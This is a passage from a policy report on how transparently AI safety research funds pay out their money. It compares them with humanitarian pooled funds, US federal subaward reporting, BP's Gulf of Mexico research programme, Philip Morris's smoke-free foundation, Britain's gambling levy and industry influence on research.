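Pooled funds have passed on a much larger share of their money to local groups than other routes have. OCHA's country funds gave 18% of their money directly to local and national actors in 2016 and 46% in 2025. The share rose recently partly because the funds' total fell, but the amount for local groups also grew. Then the United States pledged $2bn to the funds. Pearson and Rieger doubted in May 2026 that the funds could grow so quickly and still increase the local share. In July, Usher (2026) reported in *Cash-strapped UN agencies receive lion’s share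 of humanitarian pooled funds* that the direct share for local NGOs had fallen sharply while UN agencies took more. The UN promised to do better in the next round. A pooled fund for AI safety that suddenly received ten times its usual income might likewise favour a few large institutes that could spend it quickly.

### The US duty to report subawards

In the United States, an organisation that passes on part of a federal grant makes a "subaward". The federal agency has no direct legal relationship with the final recipient, so the organisation in the middle has to report the subaward. The Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act of 2006 created a public website for this data, USAspending.gov. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes how the system works in *Federal Spending Transparency* (2023).

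An organisation must report every subaward of $30,000 or more by the end of the month after it makes the subaward. The report includes the recipient's name and identifier, the amount, the date and the purpose. According to the General Services Administration's *Subaward Reporting Now Available in SAM.gov* (2025), organisations have filed these reports since March 2025 in SAM.gov, the government registration portal that the agency runs, and the public can read them there.

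The reporting duty exempts organisations whose gross income was below $300,000 in the previous year. It also excludes payments for goods or services, which count as contracts rather than grant subawards, and the paying organisation decides which label applies. The duty covers only the first transfer, so if a university passes money to an institute that then pays a second university, the last payment may not appear.

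#### Wrong entries

The GAO tested nearly 6m grant subaward records from October 2010 to August 2023. About 25% were probably duplicates, and 40 records had each been copied at least 100 times. One record listed a subaward of $1 quintillion, and five others listed amounts larger than the annual output of the US economy. Organisations had filed more than 2.4m records late, or about 40%.

For about 14% of the grants with any reported subawards, the subawards added up to more than the grant, which implies a pass-through rate above 100%. A few programmes may have legitimate reasons for this, but most of these cases are probably errors.

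Many of the duplicates seem to have had simple causes. The reporting system let users copy an old report to save time, and some then submitted the old version again along with the new one. Others may have thought they had to resubmit a running total. The system checked that users had filled in the required fields, but not whether the amounts made sense. Its administrators told the GAO they had no authority to correct entries.

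#### Missing entries

Missing subawards are harder to count. The GAO's *Grants Management* (2025) analysed 3,680 problems that auditors found at organisations that pass on federal grants. Of these, 517 mainly concerned subawards that the organisations reported late, wrongly or not at all. In one case, an auditor tested 96 subawards and found that over half, worth more than $130m, were missing from the system. Agencies' own watchdogs, the inspectors general, have found similar failures.

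The 517 cases are 14% of the problems in the analysis, which doesn't mean that 14% of subawards are missing. Auditors blamed weak internal controls in at least 199 cases, and in at least 99 the organisation didn't know or understand the rules. The GAO doesn't list deliberate concealment as a cause, though auditors might struggle to prove it.

Research grants have some of the worst reporting gaps. In *Federal Information Transparency*, Arkin (2026) told a Senate committee about two federal programmes that fund research by small businesses. The GAO estimated that about 70% of their larger, second-stage awards had at least one subcontractor or consultant, but only 10% of those it reviewed had any subaward data on USAspending.gov. Some of the missing payments may have been too small to report or counted as contracts, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many businesses didn't report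 payments they should have.

The GAO says the government has since acted on all four recommendations from 2023. The new portal checks entries automatically, the budget office has told agencies to hold grant recipients responsible for reporting, and USAspending.gov now displays warnings about errors alongside the data. The GAO was still reviewing subaward reporting in March 2026, so it is too early to say whether the records have improved much.

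### What makes a target checkable

Four features let people check the aid target or find errors in the US data. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project partly have some of these features.

| Feature | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | Defines who can apply, but has announced no target for money paid on | Same |
| Common reporting format | Partly, through US tax returns | None in its announcements |
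| Recipient-side data | Not collected in one public place | Same |
| Yearly outside review | None announced | None announced for the fund itself |

With a fixed definition, outsiders know which payments to count. Because the 2023 rules exclude food and cash handouts, Pearson and Rieger could explain why they rejected most of the World Food Programme's figure. The AI funds would need to set a target and define what counts as a payment to an outside researcher. They might, for example, promise to pay 90% of each contribution to research institutions within 18 months, measured before the institutions deduct overhead and excluding credits.

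*A common reporting format* lets a reader add up payments from different funders, but only if everyone understands each field the same way. The EU's humanitarian department told the Grand Bargain that it had tied nearly 99% of its 2024 funding tightly to particular projects, but FTS shows 2% under the same heading. Form 990 is one such format, but the Alignment Project doesn't file it. Both funds could use Candid's template for grant data instead.

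*Recipient-side data* come from the organisations that get the money, so they can include payments the giver never reported. In 2023 the Lebanese Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent each reported receiving over $220m, which accounts for much of that year's rise in the local share. The US system relies on the payer's report alone. A recipient asked to confirm a $1 quintillion payment would presumably have noticed the mistake. Neither AI fund has published a list of payments that recipients have confirmed.

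A yearly outside review makes it harder for a funder to forget its promise. The Grand Bargain's signatories commission one, though it covers more than money. The seventh, HPG (2023), by the Humanitarian Policy Group at the think tank ODI Global, covered 2022, when the direct share was 2.3%. It still found "concrete and measurable progress" by individual signatories, partly because of new policies on overhead. That judgment may be fair, but readers need to see the percentage alongside it.

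Reviewers also need money. The same group published Pearson and Rieger's study with Dutch government funds through an Oxfam programme, and both the Netherlands and Oxfam have signed the Grand Bargain. Pearson and Rieger still reported that the sector had failed, so the funding doesn't seem to have softened their conclusion. They also published their data so others could check it. The GAO is more independent, because it works for Congress and not for the agencies it audits. Britain's National Audit Office audits the department that houses the AI Security Institute, but an audit of the whole department needn't examine a single research fund such as the Alignment Project.

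### Where the comparison fails

The donors in these cases are mostly public bodies. Governments answer to parliaments and auditors for what they spend, and an organisation that accepts a US federal grant must also accept the reporting duty. AI companies have no such duty for the grants they fund themselves, and a company that disliked a new reporting rule could stop giving grants.

Legal duties explain only part of the difference. The Grand Bargain is voluntary, and the World Food Programme could refuse the 2023 rules and carry on as before. The biggest recent improvement in the aid data came when four UN agencies published lists of their partners. US organisations were legally required to report but still produced millions of late or duplicate records, so someone also has to read the reports.

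The 25% figure would be far too low for an AI safety fund. UN agencies and large charities run camps, buy medicine and deliver food, so money they keep may still help the people it was meant for. A fund that does no research of its own has little reason to keep money beyond running costs and a reserve for later grants. Its pass-through rate should eventually approach 100%, and 25% after several years would be a bad sign.

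The AI funds' grants would be easier to track because there are far fewer of them. FTS handles nearly 20,000 payments a year, while the AI Safety Fund's second round and the Alignment Project's first round made only 71 grants between them. One person could list the amount, date and recipient of each in an afternoon and ask the recipients to confirm them. The developers that pay into these funds could also make publishing these details a condition of their next contribution. Pearson and Rieger want government donors to demand the same of UN agencies, but that would require agreement among dozens of countries, whereas the AI Safety Fund would need it from only four companies and a few philanthropists.

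## What happened when other industries paid for research on their own harms

When an AI developer funds safety research, good research may find faults in the developer's own products. Oil, tobacco, gambling and drug companies have all funded research with a similar conflict of interest. For each industry, the useful questions are what the companies promised and paid, who chose the projects, what the researchers could publish, and what outsiders found when they checked.

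### BP's $500m for the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and left BP's well leaking into the Gulf of Mexico until engineers capped it 87 days later. On 24 May, while the well was still leaking, BP committed $500m over ten years to independent research on the spill, according to the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI), which resulted from that commitment.

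On 15 June BP announced $25m for three research institutions, and it planned to invite proposals for the other $475m within days. The next day the White House said that BP would consult the Gulf states' governors and local authorities about the programme. Mascarelli reported at the time, in *White House stalls oil-slick research*, that the call for proposals had stalled and that a member of the scientific panel BP had appointed said she couldn't discuss what the programme would involve.

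The dispute was about who would control the money. NRDC's *BP Is Poised to Obstruct or Buy Scientific Research in the Gulf*, a post by an environmental group, argued that BP should give the money to an independent body such as the National Academy of Sciences. The governors also wanted a say. Mississippi's governor objected that BP's ten-member board had too few people from Gulf institutions, and BP then let each of the five states add two scientists. According to Schenkman's *BP Releases Long-Awaited Plan for $500 Million for Gulf Research* (2010), BP announced in September that an alliance of the Gulf states would be in charge of distributing the money. BP and the alliance signed a contract on 14 March 2011, almost ten months after BP's promise.

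Michael Crosby, a marine scientist in Florida, complained in NPR's *'Quagmire Of Bureaucracy' Stifles Gulf Spill Research* (2011) that researchers had "literally lost a year" to politics. Rita Colwell, who chaired the board, replied that the time had gone into finding the best scientists. Both could be right, but the delay did harm because researchers could no longer sample the water as it was in 2010. By then BP had paid out $40m to about $50m for urgent work, depending on the account, or at most a tenth of the total. A slow AI safety fund has a similar problem because developers replace their models so often.

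#### What the contract required

The annotated contract that GoMRI (2015) published sets out payment terms much more exactly than the AI developers' announcements described earlier. BP was to provide about $50m a year. Before each quarter, every research team forecast its costs. An administrator checked the forecasts against the approved budgets and sent payment requests to BP, which had to transfer the money at least five business days before the quarter began. The administrator then had five business days to pass it on.

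The contract also fixed the $500m in nominal dollars, so inflation reduced what the later payments could buy. If the board didn't award all of a year's money, or a team underspent, the unused amount could drop out of that year's budget, and BP no longer had to distribute it through the programme. BP could restore the money in a later year or spend it on the same goals in another way. It had to consult the board about this but didn't need the board's approval.

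BP appointed ten of the board's 20 members and the alliance appointed the rest. Members had to be researchers or come from research institutions, and BP employees could not serve. Each side could remove its own appointees at any time without giving a reason. When the board couldn't reach a consensus, a decision needed the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 14 on a full board. BP's ten appointees could block a grant, but they couldn't approve one unless at least four of the alliance's appointees agreed. GoMRI's *Master Research Agreement* also required BP's approval for any change to the research themes, and gave BP and the alliance joint control over the wording of each call for proposals.

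Researchers could publish without BP's permission, except that BP had 60 days to review any draft that used its confidential information and ask the researchers to remove it. BP's terms were far more generous than Thinking Machines Lab's terms for its research credits.

The arrangement even gave some scientists more freedom to publish than public money did. In 2011, researchers whom the US government paid to assess the damage could not yet discuss or publish their conclusions, NPR reported, although the government did release their data. The government had a legitimate reason for the restriction, because it was preparing a legal case against BP and early publication might have weakened its evidence.

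#### Where the $500m went

GoMRI accounts for the whole sum:

| Use | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $413.1m | 82.6% |
| Data archiving | $20.6m | 4.1% |
| Outreach and communication | $15.5m | 3.1% |
| Administration and operations | $50.8m | 10.2% |
| **Total** | **$500.0m** | **100%** |

If these figures are right, BP's disbursement rate reached about 100%, counting everything it paid into the programme, and about 83% of the money went to research. Universities would have taken their overhead out of that 83%. The figures come from the programme, but they fit GoMRI's separate published list of awards. Those awards add up to $403m, $10m less than the research line in the accounts. That line also includes a project to synthesise the findings, which may explain much of the difference.

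The board gave $110m to eight groups of institutions in August 2011, and its largest round, worth $140m, is dated January 2015. By then the awards totalled $315m, including BP's early grants. More than half of the pledge had therefore gone to named recipients within four years and eight months, which is roughly on schedule for a ten-year programme.

*From Disaster to Understanding* (2021), an article in an oceanography journal, reports that research teams had to report their spending and progress every quarter, and that the managers closed a grant only after the team had returned any unspent money and proved that it had archived its data. The programme eventually produced 2,150 journal articles, and its public archive held more than 3,000 data sets by 2021.

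BP's research programme let researchers study where the oil went, how it broke down, how it affected wildlife and people's health, and how to detect and clean up a spill, but none of its five themes covered the cause of the blowout. An official commission investigated the accident and explained its cause, but BP's research money didn't pay for that work. An AI developer could similarly fund years of excellent research on the effects of its models without paying anyone to study why it released them when it did.

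#### A second $500m that moved more slowly

Under legal settlements, BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, also paid a combined $500m into a separate programme at the National Academies between 2013 and 2018. This arrangement was close to what the environmental group had wanted in 2010. By the end of 2019 the programme had spent $95m and, thanks to its investments, still held $507m, according to the National Academies' *Gulf Research Program Annual Report 2019* (2020).

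The programme spent slowly on purpose because it was meant to last for decades. The companies had paid everything they owed, but the programme had spent an amount equal to only 19% of that, including its own running costs. A large endowment for AI safety could produce the same gap. It would protect researchers if the donors' fortunes fell, but it would do little for anyone who needed results soon.

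BP's programme is a good model for AI funds in its payment schedule, publication rights and records, but its scale is harder to match. In an average year it had about five times as much to spend as the AI Safety Fund's backers promised in total. Biologists could also collect samples in the Gulf without BP's help, whereas outside researchers can't study an unreleased AI model unless the developer allows it.

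### Philip Morris International's foundation

In September 2017 the cigarette maker Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and pledged it $80m a year for 12 years, or $960m in total. *PMI Supports, WHO Opposes Smoke-Free Initiative*, an article in the trade publication Tobacco Asia, reported that the company would have no part in the foundation's governance or funding decisions, and that the foundation would own its data and be free to publish. On paper, these safeguards gave Philip Morris less influence than BP, which appointed half of its programme's board.

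Many researchers refused the money anyway. In January 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada declared that their schools would not work with the foundation, because they regarded its grants as tobacco money, according to *Heated tobacco products*. Tobacco companies had spent decades paying supposedly independent bodies for research that drew attention away from cancer and passive smoking. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) explains that legal settlements closed three such bodies in the late 1990s but did not bind Philip Morris International.

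#### What the tax return added

OpenAI's non-profit files a Form 990, and US private foundations file a version of the same form. *The Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (Legg, Peeters and colleagues, 2019), a letter to The Lancet, used the foundation's 2018 return to find out what the foundation had done with that year's $80m.

| Use in 2018 | Amount | Share of the $80m |
|---|---|---|
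| Research grants | $6.46m | 8.1% |
| Communications | $7.59m | 9.5% |
| Staff | $7.03m | 8.8% |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | $11.47m | 14.3% |
| Unspent | $47.45m | 59.3% |

The foundation spent more on communications than on research grants. Most of the communications money went to public relations firms, including $5.22m to Ogilvy, which had worked for tobacco companies for decades. Legg and colleagues thought this supported the view that the foundation mainly did public relations for Philip Morris. They also thought the foundation was struggling to find independent researchers who would take its money.

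The second conclusion seems better supported than the first. The foundation had approved another $19.2m in grants for later payment. If those count, research comes to $25.7m, which is 32% of the year's money and more than three times the communications budget. The foundation was also barely a year old at the end of 2018, and new funds are usually slow to pay, as the AI Safety Fund was. But slow grantmaking doesn't explain why a research foundation needed $7.59m for communications in its first full year. STOP's *FSFW's 2020 Tax Return Reveals Deep Links to the Tobacco Industry* (2021), a brief from a campaign group, notes that the 2019 return also disclosed public relations and media contracts.

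The Lancet letter's four authors wanted researchers to reject the foundation, and they declared that they received money from the same anti-tobacco campaign. This conflict of interest matters less because they took their figures from the foundation's own return, where any reader could check them. If Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund paid publicists more than it paid researchers, outsiders would have no such document to consult.

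Derek Yach, the foundation's president until 2021, later answered a different letter from two of the same critics. According to the Vaping Post, he argued that they had mischaracterised the foundation's relationship with its funder, and he pointed to the measures protecting its independence. He defended how the foundation made decisions but didn't address how it had spent its money in 2018.

#### Independence, then a change of wording

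The agreement between the company and the foundation made Yach's defence harder to accept. Legg, Clift and Gilmore found that the agreement tied the money to research on "tobacco harm reduction", which means moving smokers to products that may be less dangerous, such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. The company sells such products. In 2020 the parties changed the agreement's description of the foundation from free from the company's influence to free from "improper influence", and expressly allowed the two to exchange information.

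The same study followed the foundation for four years and collected over 700 documents and other items. It found all seven kinds of research that earlier work had identified as convenient for industry, such as studies that put the burden on individual smokers or present the industry's products as the solution. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers set out to look for those seven kinds, and some are so broad that much honest work would fit. One of their examples is an article that promotes medication for people who want to quit. Harm reduction also has supporters who take no tobacco money. The study shows that the foundation's output suited the company, but it doesn't show that the findings were wrong.

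More troublingly, it reports that one journal published nine articles on tobacco control policy, all by the foundation's staff or grantees, while the journal's editor-in-chief and guest editor had undeclared financial links to the foundation. The publisher later attached a warning to all nine because of "credible concerns" about the editing.

#### How the pledge ended

Philip Morris ended the pledge in September 2023 with a final payment of $122.5m. *Philip Morris International ends funding commitment*, a Tobacco Tactics page by University of Bath researchers who are critical of the foundation, notes that this was enough to keep the foundation's funding at its then-current level until 2029. That implies around $20m a year, about a quarter of the original $80m. If the 12 payments were meant to run from 2018 to 2029, the company replaced the last $480m with $122.5m.

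The foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024. It had always hoped to attract other donors, but the only contribution on its 2024 tax return was $34,698 from an unidentified source, according to STOP's *GAES 2024 Tax Return*. STOP correctly concludes that the organisation still runs on cigarette money, but a lump sum means the company can't punish the foundation by withholding next year's payment.

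Researchers view funding from AI developers differently from tobacco funding. More than 800 teams applied to the Alignment Project, which takes money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and no boycott like that of the 17 deans has held it back. This is partly because AI developers don't have the tobacco industry's record of deceiving the public about science over several decades. A safer model is also usually easier to sell, so a developer and a safety researcher often want the same result. That overlap calls for some caution, because Philip Morris could say the same about research on e-cigarettes.

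### When the law sets the payment or the disclosure

Britain has replaced voluntary contributions from gambling companies with a compulsory levy. Companies' licences used to require a yearly contribution to research, prevention and treatment, but set no minimum. GambleAware, the main charity that collected the money, asked for 0.1% of a company's gross gambling yield (the money customers stake minus their winnings), but a company could pay much less and still meet the licence condition. The charity had to plan its work around whatever companies gave, and people who study gambling harm had to decide whether to accept money that the industry could withdraw.

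Since April 2025, gambling companies in Britain have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, with online betting and casinos at the top rate. The government assigned 20% of the proceeds to research, through the public funder UK Research and Innovation, and the rest to prevention and treatment. Companies now have no say over how much they give or which researchers benefit.

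A levy at the lowest rate, 0.1%, on Anthropic's reported revenue of $16.8bn for the third quarter of 2026 would raise about $17m, more than three times what the AI Safety Fund had reported paying its second-round grantees. At 1.1% it would raise $185m. If a fifth went to research, as in Britain, research would receive about $3.4m at the lower rate and $37m at the higher. The comparison is rough because revenue isn't the same as gambling yield.

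A similar levy on American AI developers would be hard to enforce. A British gambling company can lose the licence it needs to operate if it doesn't pay, but American AI developers have no comparable licence. A levy might also weaken the argument for voluntary grants, since a company could reasonably feel it had already paid.

American drug and device makers can decide how much to pay doctors and teaching hospitals, but a 2010 law requires them to report the payments every year. The government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. It lists general payments (such as meals, travel and consulting fees), research payments and ownership stakes separately, so readers can tell a doctor's personal income from a study's budget. The database links each research payment to the lead investigator, even when the money goes to a hospital.

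Doctors and hospitals can check the entries about them and dispute mistakes before publication. The US system for federal subawards has no such check. Companies can delay an entry's publication for up to four years when the research concerns a new product, which is when outsiders may most want to know about it.

AI developers could publish the same information now, without a law requiring it, but they would need to adapt the categories. Much of the research money from drug companies pays for the trials they need to get their own products approved. The AI equivalent is a fee for testing a model to the developer's specification. Counting such fees together with grants would make a company look more generous to independent research than it is.

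| Arrangement | Who set the amount? | Who chose the research? | What could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP's programme | BP, later bound by a contract | A board of scientists, half of them BP's appointees | Awards, the contract and the programme's own accounts |
| Philip Morris's foundation | The company, which ended the pledge early | The foundation, within harm reduction | Yearly tax returns |
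| British gambling levy | The law | A public research funder | Public bodies' records |
| US drug and device makers | Each company | Often the company | A public database of payments |

### Can a company steer research that it pays for in full?

A company can influence research even if it pays in full and hides no results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens. It argues from many examples, mostly about Meta, and doesn't systematically count how often companies do these things.

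The process that matters most for grants is what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial selection. Scientists honestly disagree about methods and about which problems matter. A company funds those whose existing views suit it, then leaves them alone. With more money, these scientists publish more and get better jobs, and later they review papers and advise other funders. The field drifts towards the company's view, although nobody has lied or taken instructions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite heart research, where drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe.

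A right to publish doesn't protect against a company choosing scientists whose views already suit it, because those scientists publish what they believe. An AI developer might fund researchers who think better testing will make powerful models safe, but not those who think the developer should stop building them, even if both groups are sincere and do good work.

A company can also pay for sound research on another cause of the harm. Coca-Cola funded studies of exercise and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. According to the essay, technology companies have favoured research on how users behave over research on how the products work. Some AI grants raise the same suspicion, such as those for AI literacy or for studies of how teenagers use chatbots. Others don't fit this pattern as well, since OpenAI's mental-health grants also covered tests of a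 model's safeguards.

#### Control over what researchers can see

Technology companies control data and systems, which gives them a kind of influence that BP mostly lacked. Researchers who joined a Meta data-sharing programme waited almost two years for the data. After they had produced several papers, it emerged that nearly half of the users with identifiable political views were missing from it. The essay reports no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against.

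In another project, academics worked with Meta on experiments around the 2020 US election. Meta had to approve every design. It also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which readers of the first papers didn't know about. The academics could publish whatever they found, but because of these measures, the platform had less harmful content than usual during the study. An AI developer could just as easily change a model's safeguards during an outside test, and the testers might never notice.

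The essay's complaint about statistics is less convincing. One study from the election project found that people who left the platform were less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, which would normally count as significant, but after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, it rose to 0.076 and was no longer significant. In earlier work on the platform's benefits, Meta had accepted results below 0.1. The inconsistency is a fair point, and it favoured the company. But the correction is good practice, and the fault lies mainly with the looser standard in the earlier work.

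#### How strong is the evidence?

Evidence from other industries is stronger than the examples from technology. Studies paid for by drug and device makers report higher effectiveness than other studies, and scientists with tobacco industry funding were less likely to link passive smoking to lung cancer. Some of the difference in medicine might not come from bias, because companies have good reason to run trials of products they expect to work. That explanation is much weaker for reviews of the research on sugary drinks and obesity, since all the reviewers could draw on the same published studies. Reviews were still much more likely to find no clear link when their authors had industry funding.

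Researchers also seem to under-report their funding. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, but a database search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge the company's money. Because the first figure counts people and the second counts papers, we can't tell how many recipients failed to disclose. Some may not have published any work that the money paid for.

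One counterargument is that good rules can limit a funder's influence on research. BP's programme is the best example, with its outside reviewers, public data and freedom to publish. *From Disaster to Understanding* argues that it proves industry money can support independent and reputable science. But that is an insider account, and the programme's 2,150 articles are evidence of hard work rather than neutrality. A better test would compare BP-funded and government-funded studies of the same question, such as how quickly the marshes recovered. If their findings agreed, the safeguards probably worked.

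Even without that test, we can work out what each rule can prevent. A board that the company doesn't control makes it harder for the company to fund only friendly scientists. Publication rights stop the company from suppressing a result, and open data lets critics repeat the analysis. None of these rules widens the range of questions researchers may ask. BP had to approve changes to the research themes, and the AI Safety Fund's second-round calls covered only models developers had already released. Rules can also change after the publicity has faded, as the foundation's 2020 agreement did. BP's programme put its contract online with later changes marked, and the AI funds could do the same with their agreements with developers.

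Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that some research is impossible without industry, so they don't want universities to refuse all contact with it. They ask for full disclosure of funding and of special access to data, and for editors to consider whether the company saw the results first. In AI safety, access probably deserves more scrutiny than money, because a researcher whom developers would never choose can ask a philanthropy for a grant, but only a developer can provide access to its unreleased models.
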